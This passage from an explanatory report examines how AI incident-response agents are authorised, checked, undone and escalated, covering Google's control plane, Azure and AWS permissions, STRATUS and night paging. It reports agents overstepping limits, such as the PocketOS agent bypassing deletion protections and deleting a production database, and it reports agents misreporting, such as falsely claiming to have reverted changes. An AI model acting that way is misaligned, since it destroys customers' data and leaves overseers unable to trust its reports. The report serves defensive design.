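At Google, that program is a control plane called Actus. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how it handles a request, and the same steps could apply to the invented agent's request at 03:12 to restart checkout.

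The agent identifies itself with its own account, separate from any engineer's, and receives access only when it needs it. It chooses from a filtered list of available actions. The control plane fills in the details, such as which program to restart, and turns the request into an exact plan. The control plane then performs a dry run, which predicts the plan's effect without changing anything. It checks that the action targets an open incident and looks for other actions already under way. It also scores the risk from facts such as releases in progress, the time of day and how much more unreliability the service is allowed that period.

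If the risk is high or production is behaving unusually, the control plane downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it. Otherwise, if the agent is within its rate limit, the control plane carries out the restart and keeps checking whether it has succeeded. At any time, engineers can use a "Red Button" to pause every agent's current actions, block new ones or withdraw L3 everywhere.

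Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the purpose of these checks. The gaps in the last column below are inferences from how the checks work.

| Check | What it catches | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | An agent taking a step reserved for people | A bad request from the right agent |
| Access on demand | Use of old access that no current task needs | Access granted because of a wrong diagnosis |
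| Dry run | A restart that would affect more machines than intended | Effects the prediction leaves out, such as a rush of customers retrying their payments |
| Open incident | A "repair" to a healthy system | The wrong repair during a real incident |
| Concurrent actions | A restart while an engineer is rolling back the same program | Changes that people make without using the control plane |
| Risk score | A routine action at a dangerous time | A wrong action that looks routine |
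| Downgrade to L2 | A risky action the agent would have taken alone | Whatever a tired engineer approves |
| Rate limit | An agent restarting checkout over and over | The first restart |
| Red Button | Further actions once someone notices a problem | Actions that have already finished |

Several of these checks would probably have stopped the PocketOS deletion. No open incident justified it, and a dry run should have shown that the volume held production data. A rate limit would not have helped, because the deletion took only one request, and nobody could have reached an emergency stop within nine seconds.

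The downgrade is a problem at night. A checkout service that is failing most payments is behaving unusually by definition. If that alone sends the request to an engineer, the company has to wait for her to wake up, which autonomous mode was meant to avoid. If the threshold is too high, the check seldom sends a request to an engineer at all. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't publish Google's threshold, so a company copying the design would have to set its own.

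The control plane also can't check a request that never reaches it. Abdelwahab says that Railway had already built protections against accidental deletion, but the agent bypassed them by calling the older endpoint directly. Google also builds safety checks into the underlying tools, so that no caller, human or agent, can take down production alone. For example, before traffic is diverted from one group of machines, software confirms that the others have enough spare capacity. Few companies can rebuild all their tools this way. The checkout company could at least configure its systems to accept the agent's changes only through the control plane, and remove old tokens from anywhere the agent can read.

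### Borrowed rights on Azure, an elevated role on AWS

When a customer creates an Azure SRE Agent, Azure also creates a managed identity, which is a software account with no password for the customer to manage. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* describes two levels of access, Reader and Privileged. At the Privileged level, the agent can change resources of the types it finds in the groups the customer selects. If the invented company kept checkout and its payment database in one group, the agent could get write access to both. The company would do better to create a custom role that allows only restarts and rollbacks, and assign it for the checkout program alone.

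At both permission levels, even Reader, the agent can acknowledge and close alerts and change monitoring settings across the whole subscription, which may contain many of a customer's systems. It could therefore silence the alert that would have told people about an outage. Microsoft's list of commands the agent can run also includes granting roles. If a company gives the agent's identity the right to grant roles, the agent could widen its own permissions.

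Microsoft blocks delete and remove commands, whatever the agent's permissions. This is a useful protection against another incident like PocketOS, but an agent can do serious harm without those commands. For example, it could stop every payment by reducing checkout to zero running copies.

If the managed identity lacks a permission, the agent can use an administrator's. It first tries the command under its own identity and receives an error. It then shows a "Grant permissions" button instead of the usual "Approve action" button. When an administrator clicks it, the agent reruns the command with the administrator's credentials. The command still fails if the administrator lacks the required permissions.

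Microsoft calls these permissions temporary, but they can last longer than one command. In a deep investigation, the agent reuses the administrator's token for every operation in that task, though not for other tasks. An administrator who means to allow one restart may be giving the agent her access for the rest of the investigation, and that access is probably wider than anything the company would have given the agent directly.

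AWS DevOps Agent makes changes through a separate elevated role that the customer creates for directed actions. The customer can therefore decide in advance what the role allows, instead of depending on the rights of whoever is on duty. According to AWS, the role's template includes conditions that guard against the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone who lacks a permission tricks a program that has it into acting for them.

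These arrangements leave different answers to the question of who made a change.

| Arrangement | Whose rights the change uses | Who appears in the record | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's control plane | The agent's | The agent, under its own unique identity | A person is answerable only if the record also points to the authorisation |
| Azure's managed identity | The agent's | The agent and its managed identity, with the reason for the action | The same |
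| Azure's on-behalf-of grant | The administrator's | The administrator, as the person who granted the permissions | Other logs may not distinguish her own changes from the agent's |
| AWS's elevated role | Those of a role made for the purpose | The operator who approved the action | There is no such operator if the agent acts alone |

AWS's approach is the clearest when every change needs approval, because an investigator knows whom to ask. It would not work for an autonomous restart at 03:12, when the only human approval is a document that the head of payments engineering signed weeks earlier. The record would have to name both the agent and that document. An on-behalf-of grant is the riskiest approach for the person the agent acts for, because an auditor could attribute to that person a command they never saw.

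Attribution gets harder still when an agent delegates work. Google's AI Operator can start sub-agents to investigate part of a problem, and if they share one identity, the record won't show which of them made a request. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that a new service, AWS IAM for Agents, gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity. AWS announced the service at re:Invent, and KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) described the identities as a preview on 2 December. They would help an investigator trace a restart to the sub-agent that requested it, but the investigator would still have to find out who was responsible for deploying that sub-agent.

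### Rules that the agent cannot rewrite

AWS also sells the parts of a control plane to companies that build their own agents. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service, released in March, that intercepts each request from an agent to a tool and checks it against the company's policies. The checks run outside the agent's code, so a security team can change the rules without changing the agent.

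At first, policies checked each request separately. A rule could stop the agent from touching the payment database, but it couldn't enforce "one restart per incident", because that depends on what the agent has already done. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a tutorial, introduces policies that take earlier actions into account. They can enforce the order of steps, limit the total money at risk in a session and require human approval for high-value actions.

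They can also reduce an agent's permissions automatically when no person is involved. This is sensible for an agent left running by accident. But an incident-response agent is most useful when everyone is asleep, so a company that turned this on without considering night-time incidents could leave the agent unable to act when checkout fails overnight.

In December AWS previewed another service, AWS Greenlight. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), Greenlight denies an agent all tools and network destinations until the company allows them. A language model drafts policies from the company's runbooks, security standards and records of past tool calls. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning, a way of proving mathematically that something follows from a set of rules, to find conflicting policies and any routes to resources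 the agent shouldn't reach. Before accepting a change, the company can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked.

The network restriction could have stopped the PocketOS agent from calling Railway directly, if the agent had no approved reason to contact that address. Searching for unintended routes also helps, because a person reading policies one at a time could easily miss a combination that gives access to the database.

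AWS's claims for Greenlight go further than this. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports a calculation by Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, in which an agent with a 0.1% error rate, running for 1,000 steps, has only about a 35% chance of success. The formula, which assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the task, gives a slightly higher figure:

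(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 37%

Garman said that mathematical logic leaves an agent no way to break a specified rule. That may be true, but many errors break no rule. If the rules caught half of the errors and the agent always recovered after being blocked, the error rate would fall to 0.05% and the chance of success would rise to about 61%. So the proof doesn't establish AWS's claim, quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* (2026), that agents using Greenlight "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks".

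The rules may also be wrong, because a language model drafts them partly from the agent's past behaviour. If the agent has often restarted a program that it should have left alone, the draft may treat those restarts as normal. Somebody who knows the service has to notice this before approving the policy. Help Net Security describes early users, such as Delta Air Lines, as planning to use Greenlight, so there is no record yet of how well it works in practice.

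### Separating read access from write access

An agent looking for the cause of an outage needs to read widely because the fault could be almost anywhere, but to restart checkout it needs access to only one program. Designs that separate investigation from action can therefore combine wide read access with narrow write access. Bilal and colleagues propose a contract that similarly separates drafting a change from applying it, and the survey by Zhao and colleagues includes investigators with read-only access.

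Google's AI Alert agent has read-only access, and a separate agent, AI Operator, can act on AI Alert's findings. AWS runs its agent's investigation code in a sandbox, an isolated environment it creates for a single investigation. Any command from the sandbox to the customer's systems passes through an intermediary that allows only read operations.

The separation also gives some protection against planted instructions. The investigating agent reads logs, which may contain text written by outsiders. If that text misleads the agent, it still can't change anything, but it can pass a false conclusion to the agent that has write access. The second agent or the control plane therefore has to recheck important facts, such as the payment success rate, instead of relying on the first agent's summary.

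Read access can also turn into write access. The PocketOS agent gained the power to delete the database by reading a file. For this reason, Microsoft blocks its agent from the store that holds passwords and keys. AWS lets customers give its agent permission to decrypt data during investigations. That may help diagnose some faults, but a company should first check whether the data includes credentials.

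### When a permitted action is the wrong one

None of these controls can ensure that the agent's diagnosis is correct. In one case that Papapanagiotou and colleagues present, AI Operator misidentified the cause of an incident and failed to fix it. A second model then criticised its reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan to improve it.

The same could happen at the invented checkout company. Suppose the payment database is overloaded, but the agent blames the latest checkout release. The release is under 24 hours old and nothing has shipped since. An incident is open, fewer than 90% of payments are succeeding and nobody else is changing checkout. A rollback therefore meets every condition in the authorisation. The agent uses its own identity, the dry run shows the expected version and the risk score is low.

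The control plane would have blocked a database failover, so the company has avoided a mistake that could have cost $400,000. But although the rollback finishes without an error, payments keep failing and the company is still losing $500 a minute.

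## How a wrong action is detected and undone

The agent at the hypothetical checkout company has rolled back a release unrelated to the outage. Software or a person now has to notice that payments are still failing, then decide whether to reinstall the newer release and whether the agent may try something else. This mistake is fairly easy to fix, but others are much harder because the action destroys what the company would need to reverse it.

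### Four classes of action

| Class | How the company undoes the action | Example at checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly reversible | It puts the old setting back | Traffic shift between two healthy data centres |
| Reversible by a compensating action | It takes a new action that makes up for the effects | Release rollback: reinstall the newer release and correct any orders the older one mishandled |
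| Reversible only from a backup | It copies back saved data and loses whatever changed since | Deletion of a database that has a recent copy elsewhere |
| Irreversible | It can't | Deletion with no backup |

Nobody can undo the restart of a checkout service, because it erases the program's memory, including any payments in progress and possibly the evidence of what went wrong. But if the service keeps everything important in its database, that loss does little harm. A company therefore has to consider both whether it could undo an action and whether it would ever need to.

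A database failover usually belongs in the second class. The database team can copy new payments from the standby to the original database and switch back. But if the standby was a few seconds behind, the payments it had not yet received exist only on the original machine. The team may be able to recover them by hand, unless an automatic process has already wiped that machine to build a new standby.

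An action's class therefore depends on the state of the system as well as on the command. If a traffic shift overloads the second data centre and crashes it, restoring the old setting won't fix the crash. A rollback is riskier if the newer release changed how the database stores orders, because the older release may not be able to read them.

Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes an example involving Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, which is not an incident-response agent. A user asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each move then destroyed a file. If the folder had existed, the same commands would have been harmless and easy to reverse. When the user asked for the files back, the agent looked for them in the folder it had failed to create. Another coding agent, Replit's, deleted a production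 database and wrongly told the user that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered his data.

Neither agent had established which class its action belonged to. Before approving a request, a control plane should therefore check the facts that determine the class, such as how far the standby is behind and how old the latest backup is. Vanlightly also points out that undoing a change often depends on preparation, such as logging each operation before applying it, keeping old versions of data and storing backups that the agent can read but not change.

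### The no-regression rule in STRATUS

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, propose a formal rule for undoing an agent's mistakes. Under this rule, transactional no-regression, STRATUS has to undo any repair plan that leaves the system in a worse state. "Worse" refers to a severity score:

*μ* = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service agreements + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w* are positive numbers, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Before carrying out a plan, the agent records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands, while a lock keeps STRATUS's other agents from changing anything, and recalculates the score. If the score has risen, a separate undo agent reverses all the changes; otherwise, they stay. The system's score therefore never ends up higher than it was at the start, however many plans the agent completes.

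Before each change, STRATUS saves the state of the part of the system that will be affected and adds it to a stack. The undo agent restores these saved states in reverse order, starting with the latest. This suits platforms such as Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines and continually adjusts them to match a written description, because STRATUS can undo a change by giving the platform the old description. STRATUS refuses commands that cannot be undone or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

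The guarantee does not apply while a plan is running. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the agent stops every copy of a program, installs a faulty version and starts three copies. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. Other agents never see the higher scores, but customers would notice the outage.

The rule also allows changes that achieve nothing. The mistaken checkout rollback does not change the score, so the agent may leave the rollback in place. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues had STRATUS return to the starting state before trying another plan.

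### What undo added in tests

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks in which an agent must repair faults introduced into small cloud applications. All the results below use GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| System | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Best baseline agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
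| STRATUS with a single attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |

STRATUS solved nine AIOpsLab problems with undo and three without it, which suggests that changes left behind by a failed repair often made the next attempt harder. Undo made no difference on ITBench, largely because a restart can clear eight of the problems there, and the agent seldom made changes that needed reversing on those eight. The evidence that undo improves repairs is therefore a difference of six problems on one benchmark.

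The ability to undo changes may still be useful even when it doesn't raise the success rate. Chen and colleagues note that leftover changes can weaken a system without triggering an alert, and neither benchmark would necessarily count that as a failure.

Retrying is also slow. STRATUS averaged 13.5 minutes per problem on AIOpsLab and almost 29 minutes on ITBench, while the invented company's engineer needs 25 minutes. Newer models may be faster, but the 2-minute agent in the invented case has to be right the first time, and STRATUS was right on its first attempt for only two of the 13 AIOpsLab problems.

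### Why the guarantee fails for a checkout failover

The rule assumes that only one agent is changing the system and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. A payment database in use meets neither condition. STRATUS's lock stops its own agents from making changes, but not engineers, other automated tools or customers. If the agent failed over at 03:12 and later restored the database to its exact state at that time, it would erase every payment made since.

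Undo also can't reverse actions taken outside the company. By the time the agent reverses a failover, banks may have charged customers' cards and merchants may have shipped goods. If the database has lost the matching records, someone has to compare it with the banks' records and issue refunds or re-enter orders. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an application's own data and its dealings with outside systems may need this kind of compensation.

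*SAFEFLOW* (2025), a proposed protocol for agent systems, logs whether each action is complete and which later steps depend on it, so that a failure triggers a rollback of only the affected steps. A company could use such a log to find everything its agent did after the failover, but the log would not show what banks and merchants did.

The severity score is also a problem because it doesn't count lost payments. A failover that discarded the last few seconds of payments but cleared every alert would lower the score, so the agent wouldn't undo it. The company might not discover the $400,000 mistake until merchants complained.

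### Checking whether an action worked

A command can succeed without fixing anything, so the agent has to measure whether the service is working. STRATUS checks whether the alert has cleared, whether users' requests succeed and whether the system's components are healthy. In one test, a program was running the wrong executable file. Every component looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. Because STRATUS also checked the requests, it kept looking, found the error and brought the failures down to zero. For checkout, the most important measurement is the share of payments that succeed.

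The agent also needs to see enough payments to judge whether the problem is fixed. Suppose the company wants evidence that more than 90% are succeeding again. If the true rate were only 90%, the chance of 29 successes in a row would be 0.9^29, or about 5%. At ten payments a minute, the agent would need about three minutes to see 29 payments. A real check would take longer, because it has to allow for customers whose cards the bank rightly declines.

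Three minutes is still too short to catch a fault that comes back. If a release slowly fills the program's memory, the program may run normally for an hour after a restart. The agent therefore needs a quick check to decide whether to try another fix, and a longer watch before anyone closes the incident. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes such a design for a cloud provider's network. An agent tests the repaired device immediately, monitors it through a "bake-in period", and rolls the change back if measurements fall below set limits.

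An outage can grow or fade by itself, so it is hard to tell whether an action made things worse. The checkout authorisation lets the agent restart at most a quarter of the program's copies at once, so the restarted copies can be compared with the rest. If only the restarted copies begin completing payments, the restart probably helped. If no copy improves, the fault may lie in something they share, such as the database, and the agent has learned this without restarting the rest.

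The agent that makes a repair shouldn't also decide what counts as success. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a separate "health judge" writes the tests, based on a person's description of a healthy service. The repairing agent can't loosen these tests to declare success early. The tests can still miss a problem that the description left out, so people can also start a repair themselves, and the system then adds a test for that problem.

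### When the agent has to stop

STRATUS may retry up to nine times, and it retried at least five times in more than 30% of the AIOpsLab problems. A limit of nine would be far too high for checkout. If each attempt took two minutes to carry out and three to check, it would cost the company $2,500. The original attempt and nine failed retries would take 50 minutes and cost $25,000, twice the cost of waiting for the engineer.

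Repeated fixes can also keep an outage going. Suppose the agent restarts checkout when the real problem is an overloaded payment database. Each restart empties the program's cache, so the program has to ask the database for the same information again. Customers whose payments failed also try again. If each attempt fails with probability *f* and customers try up to four times, the average number of requests per customer is:

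1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³

When 10% of attempts fail, each payment makes about 1.1 database requests on average, and when 90% fail, it makes about 3.4. The database therefore gets over three times its usual traffic when it is least able to handle it, more payments fail, and the agent sees a reason to restart checkout again. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports a similar mistake by a coding agent, which noticed a program using 401% of a processor core and then started more background servers.

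An undo is another change to a struggling system, so it should count towards the limit on actions. The checkout authorisation already makes the agent stop after one restart and one rollback, or sooner if payments fall further, monitoring data disappears or someone else starts changing checkout. A failed undo should stop it too. In each case, the agent should hand over to an engineer and report what it changed and what it has reversed. The AIOpsLab results support reversing a failed fix before trying another, but they are less relevant when the agent is about to hand over. Reinstalling the newer checkout release would restart the program and add load to the database, so it is probably better to leave the older version running and let the engineer choose.

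### When the agent reports its own recovery

The company also can't take an agent's word that it has undone something. In one case from Al Hasan and Biswas, a developer told a coding agent to add code to a live service without changing the existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then claimed to have reverted the change when it hadn't.

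Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 problem reports from the public GitHub pages of 13 AI models and coding tools. Three language models voted on which reports described safety failures in ordinary use, leaving 789 candidates. Human reviewers confirmed 547, all about coding assistants rather than incident-response agents. They rated 176 as high severity (serious but recoverable with a lot of manual work) and 150 as critical (immediate and irreversible harm), together nearly 60% of the confirmed reports.

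That doesn't mean that 60% of agents' mistakes are serious, let alone 60% of their tasks. People are more likely to report a deleted database than a small error they fixed themselves, and they have no reason to report an agent that stopped safely. The number of tasks behind the reports is also unknown. If the 326 serious failures came from 10,000 tasks, the rate would be about 3%, but with ten million tasks it would be about 0.003%. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that their figures aren't failure rates per task, but still conclude that agents "rarely fail safely", which a collection of reported failures can't establish. The collection is more useful as a list of things to guard against, including 134 cases of destructive operations and 86 in which an agent claimed, without evidence, to have done something.

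*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested whether agents with explicit instructions can repair the harm they cause. Each AIR rule names a tool, describes a harmful result to look for after the agent uses it, and explains how to contain the harm and restore a safe state. The agent then abandons its original task and writes a new rule to block similar plans.

Agents usually recovered from incidents where recovery was possible. Coding agents using GPT-5 recovered from all 122 incidents that Xiao and colleagues scored for recovery, agents in simulated homes from 134 of 143, and agents using a web browser from 43 of 47. But the coding incidents came from only 7 of the 25 categories in the test. Xiao and colleagues did not score recovery for the other 18, which include deleting sensitive files and posting them online, because they considered the harm irreversible.

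Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules knowing the test's risk categories, so these results are a best case for a company facing an unfamiliar failure. When a language model wrote the rules instead, some called for impossible remedies, such as restoring a deleted file. AIR also relies on the agent to judge the result of its own action, so an agent as mistaken as Gemini CLI was might not detect the error.

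With coding agents, AIR took about 7 seconds to detect an incident and another 10.5 to respond. That is fast enough to limit the damage from a program that is still running. But AIR would not have saved the PocketOS database, because it checks for harm only after an action has finished.

### A claim of zero critical incidents

Malik, who works on networking at Microsoft Azure, makes the strongest claim for an agent in production. He reports that a system at "a major cloud provider" resolves over 90% of well-understood network incidents by itself, with "zero critical incidents". He also reports that fewer than 5% of its repairs were unnecessary, and that none of those affected customers.

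Malik describes a system that saves a device's configuration before changing it and blocks any action that could affect too many devices or services. If the system's failure rate for one type of incident gets too high, it automatically loses some of its autonomy for that type.

The evidence is much thinner. Malik doesn't define "critical" or give the number of incidents or actions. He says the deployment lasted "multiple months" but doesn't give dates. He also says "a small percentage" of attempts were rolled back, but doesn't give the figure, the length of the bake-in period or the limits that trigger a rollback. He explains the zero by saying that no potentially harmful action reached production "without appropriate verification". That describes only the system's checks, and an action can pass them all and still do harm.

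The most important omission is the number of actions, because without it nobody can use the 3/*n* rule to put an upper limit on the true rate of critical incidents. A large cloud provider's agent may well have taken tens of thousands of actions, but a company cannot check this from Malik's paper before relying on the claim.

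## Escalation at night, and what happens if nobody answers

When an agent reaches the limit of what it may do alone, it has to escalate, which means passing the incident or decision to a person, and to the next person if the first doesn't answer. At night, the first person is probably asleep. Paging software has handled escalation for years, but it only determines whom to call next. A company whose agent can change production also needs a default on silence, a rule for what the agent does if nobody answers within a set time.

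### From the alert to the manager

PagerDuty sells paging software, and its guide *Escalation Policies* describes three levels of escalation as common among its customers. The software first calls someone on the team that maintains the service. If she doesn't acknowledge the page (confirm that she has seen it), the software calls a second responder. At PagerDuty, this is the previous week's first responder, who still remembers recent problems. The third level is the technical leads and the engineering manager. The most important services may have a fourth level of senior engineering leaders.

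At the invented company, a night when nobody answers and the agent can't fix the fault might go like this.

| Time | What happens | Loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| 03:10 | The alert fires and the paging tool calls the on-call engineer. The agent starts investigating at the same moment. | $0 |
| 03:12 | The agent has a likely cause. It makes any change its authorisation allows. Otherwise it adds its findings and a request for approval to the page. | $1,000 |
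| 03:15 | The tool calls the second responder. | $2,500 |
| 03:20 | The tool calls the engineering manager. | $5,000 |
| 03:25 | The tool calls the head of payments engineering, then starts again from the top of the list. | $7,500 |

If the engineer answers the first call, payments are working by 03:35 and the outage costs $12,500. If only the second responder wakes and also needs 25 minutes, the outage costs $15,000.

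The five-minute waits here are much shorter than those some companies use. PagerDuty waits 30 minutes by default before trying the next person, according to its *Escalation Policy Basics*. With that wait, the second responder in the checkout example would get the call at 03:40 and restore payments at 04:05, after the company had lost $27,500. According to its public staff handbook, GitLab sets the wait at 10 minutes for its customer support operations team and repeats the whole sequence up to five times.

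For checkout, each minute cut from the wait saves $500 whenever the first person misses the call, so PagerDuty's warning that a very short wait doesn't make a service more reliable is wrong there. Its warning that a very short wait puts stress on both responders is harder to dismiss. PagerDuty's *The State of Digital Operations Report 2021* (2021) found that the more often people fixed problems outside working hours, the more likely they were to quit. PagerDuty inferred who had quit from which users left its platform, which is a rough measure, and a correlation doesn't show that night work was the reason. Even so, a company has good reason not to wake three people for every alert.

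An agent could reduce night calls by trying its own fix first. Suppose its restarts work nine times in ten. If the company delays the page until 03:15 to give the agent time to act and check the result, it loses an extra $2,500 in one incident in ten, or $250 per incident on average. In return, the engineer sleeps through the other nine. But the paging tool should run the timer and call her at 03:15 unless payments have recovered, because if the agent runs the timer and then crashes, nobody gets a call.

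### When a page only looks answered

An agent can accidentally stop a paging tool from waking people by acknowledging an alert. PagerTree's *Escalation Policies* says that once a user acknowledges an alert, or connected software resolves it, PagerTree notifies no further levels. Bacancy, a consultancy that sets up Azure SRE Agent for clients, reports that the agent acknowledges the alert as its first step in each incident. If the paging tool treats that as a person's answer, it never calls the second responder, even if the agent later asks for approval and gets no reply. The company should let the agent add notes to a page but allow only people to acknowledge it.

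A person may acknowledge the agent's request and fall asleep again before making a decision, so the request needs its own deadline. If she hasn't decided by then, the calls resume.

A page's status can also be misleading once the escalation list runs out. Datadog's *Escalation Policies* describes a setting that marks an unanswered page as resolved after every step and repeat has run. PagerTree marks such an alert as dropped. An agent should never treat a page's status as evidence that the service has recovered.

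### How long people take to respond

The most useful public figures come from *What does good incident management look like?*, incident.io's benchmark study of more than 100,000 incidents. The company sells on-call software, so it has an interest in presenting better tools as the solution to slow responses. Its customers may also be better organised than companies without such software.

The study measures the time from an alert to the first message a person sends in the incident's chat channel. The median was 4.1 minutes at companies with fewer than 250 employees and 4.7 minutes at those with 1,000 or more. People took nearly twice as long overnight. The scale on the study's hour-by-hour chart ends at 400 seconds, which suggests the median stayed below seven minutes even at the slowest hours.

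That is much faster than the invented engineer's 25 minutes, but a first message doesn't resolve the incident. The median time to confirm that an alert was a real incident was 13 minutes at the smallest companies and almost 20 at the largest, with day and night combined. After that, someone has to choose a fix and apply it, so 25 minutes at night is plausible.

Medians also don't show the nights when nobody responds. Depending on company size, 16% or 17% of pages moved up a level because the first person didn't react. The study's suggested reasons include poor phone signal, people not realising they are on call, and email being set up as the only notification. It doesn't give a separate rate for the night, when 23.2% of pages arrive. If the first and second responders each independently miss 16% of pages, both miss about one in 39. The true figure is probably higher, because a failed phone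 network can cut off both at once.

### Five arrangements for an absent engineer

Security companies have more experience than agent vendors with acting for customers who are asleep. Managed detection and response firms employ analysts who watch customers' systems around the clock and can isolate a computer or lock an account during an attack. Most of the examples below involve these analysts responding to attacks rather than AI agents responding to outages, but the firms also had to decide what to do when a customer doesn't answer.

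| Arrangement | If nobody answers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and wait | Nothing changes | The outage lasts until someone wakes |
| Act after a veto period | The agent acts when the period ends | The delay costs money, and a warning that nobody reads prevents no mistakes |
| Contain now, ask before the full fix | The containment stays or lapses, and the full fix waits | The containment does harm of its own, or ends too soon |
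| Act and notify | The agent has already acted | A wrong action goes unnoticed until morning |
| Wider authority at set hours | The agent waits by day and acts by night | The agent has the most freedom when the fewest people are watching |

Darktrace sells software that can block attacks automatically, but Darktrace (2022) describes a customer that had set the software to wait for human approval. At 06:36 it proposed blocking a device that had downloaded a suspicious file, and nobody approved the block. At 06:59 the device downloaded XorDDoS, malware that uses infected machines to flood other systems with traffic. Someone isolated the device at 08:54. A person had 23 minutes to prevent the infection, two fewer than the engineer in the invented example needs. Darktrace claims that automatic blocking would have prevented the whole attack, but that is a vendor's guess about what would have happened.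 The customer's firewall seems to have blocked the malware's attempts to contact its operators, so the delay may have done little harm.

Microsoft specifies what happens when someone approves or denies a proposal in Azure SRE Agent's review mode, but not what happens if nobody responds. Only the agent's administrators can approve proposals, so everyone on the escalation list needs that role. Otherwise the company could wake a manager who can't approve anything. Review mode doesn't require approval for emails or chat messages, so the agent can keep sending requests for help.

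The security company Rapid7 offered a veto period and later dropped it. In the older version of its Active Response service, customers could speed up or cancel an isolation through Slack before it ran. *MDR vs. The Inevitable*, Rapid7's collection of customer incidents, describes a case in which the isolation went ahead after a 10-minute grace period. Rapid7 (2020) promoted cancellation as a protection against mistakes such as taking an online shop's payments server offline. But *Response Actions and Active Response 2.0* (2023) announced that Rapid7 was removing the decision prompt to reduce time to action, complexity and setup time. Rapid7 published no figures on how often customers used the veto to stop a mistake, which would have been the best evidence for or against it.

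Sophos's *MDR threat response* describes the clearest written rule for what happens when nobody answers. In its "Collaborate" mode, the customer must authorise each response, but can tick a box that lets Sophos's analysts act alone if they have phoned every contact and nobody has acknowledged. This is better than a fixed time limit because it guarantees that Sophos has tried everyone on the list.

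Containment gives people time to decide on the full fix. The block that Darktrace proposed would have lasted an hour. Critical Insight's *Rapid Quarantine*, a similar service, isolates a machine and leaves the next step to the customer. Customers choose in advance which machines it should isolate at once, which it should isolate only with approval, and which it should only alert them about. At checkout, the agent could limit customers' automatic retries to protect a struggling database, but wait for a person before any failover. The company would have to add this limit and its expiry to the agent's authorisation. The overload may return while everyone is still asleep if the limit expires after an hour, but a limit that never expires may turn away paying customers all morning.

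When an agent acts first and notifies people afterward, as in Azure's autonomous mode, a lack of response can't delay the action. The risk is that the action fails and nobody reads the message. A failed action should therefore trigger a page that wakes someone, as well as a notification.

Vendors can also change the default arrangement. Microsoft's default for incident response plans was review in March 2026 and autonomous by June. If a customer created a plan in each of those months and kept the default, only the March plan would wait for an answer.

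Darktrace lets customers restrict automatic responses to certain times. Triage Warden's *Agentic AI Response*, which describes a small security product, includes separate autonomy rules for business hours and off-hours. The time of day is only a rough guide to who is available. An engineer may be at her laptop at 03:10 working on another fault, and her whole team may be away at 15:00 on a public holiday. It would be more accurate to widen the agent's authority only after the paging tool has called everyone and nobody has acknowledged.

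### When acting beats waiting

A company can estimate which actions are worth taking when nobody answers. Suppose an outage costs *L* dollars a minute and a person would end it after *T* minutes. The agent would end it after *t* minutes if it chose the right action, which it does with probability *p*. If it chooses wrong, it causes added harm *H*, and the person still has to fix the original fault.

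Waiting costs *LT*. Acting costs *Lt* if the agent is right and *LT* + *H* if it is wrong, so the average cost of acting is:

*pLt* + (1 − *p*)(*LT* + *H*)

This is less than *LT* when:

*p* × *L* × (*T* − *t*) > (1 − *p*) × *H*

The left side is the average saving from a faster recovery, and the right side is the average harm from mistakes. At checkout, *L* is $500, *T* is 25 and *t* is 2. If the agent is right 90% of the time, the left side is 0.9 × $500 × 23, or $10,350. The right side is a tenth of *H*, so the agent should act only if a mistake would add less than $103,500. A mistaken restart would add $2,500, which is well within that limit. A mistaken failover would add $400,000, so the agent should fail over only if *p* exceeds 400,000/411,500, or about 97.2%.

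The limit depends heavily on how soon a person could act.

| Time until a person restores payments | Limit on *H* if *p* = 0.8 | Limit on *H* if *p* = 0.9 | *p* needed for a $400,000 failover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes: engineer at her desk by day | $10,000 | $22,500 | 99.4% |
| 25 minutes: first call answered at night | $46,000 | $103,500 | 97.2% |
| 55 minutes: first call missed, 30-minute wait | $106,000 | $238,500 | 93.8% |
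| 290 minutes: payments down until 08:00 | $576,000 | $1,296,000 | 73.5% |

The company should shorten *T* rather than let an agent that is right only three times in four fail over the database, even though the rule supports the failover if nobody will restore payments before 08:00. It can add people to the escalation list, or pass on-call duty between regions so that someone is always awake, as GitLab does. Either change is probably far cheaper than accepting a one-in-four chance of losing $400,000.

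If the first calls go unanswered, *T* should cover only the remaining wait, because the company can't recover the money it has already lost. But each missed call makes a long wait more likely, so the estimate of *T* may rise during the night.

The same arithmetic shows when a veto period is worth having. A 10-minute veto period at checkout reduces the average saving by 0.9 × $500 × 10, or $4,500. If a wrong action would cost $100,000, the agent's mistakes cost $10,000 per incident on average. A person would have to catch at least 45% of them for the veto period to pay for itself, which is unlikely if she is asleep. For a restart, mistakes cost only $250 per incident on average, so a 10-minute veto period would lose money even if she caught every one.

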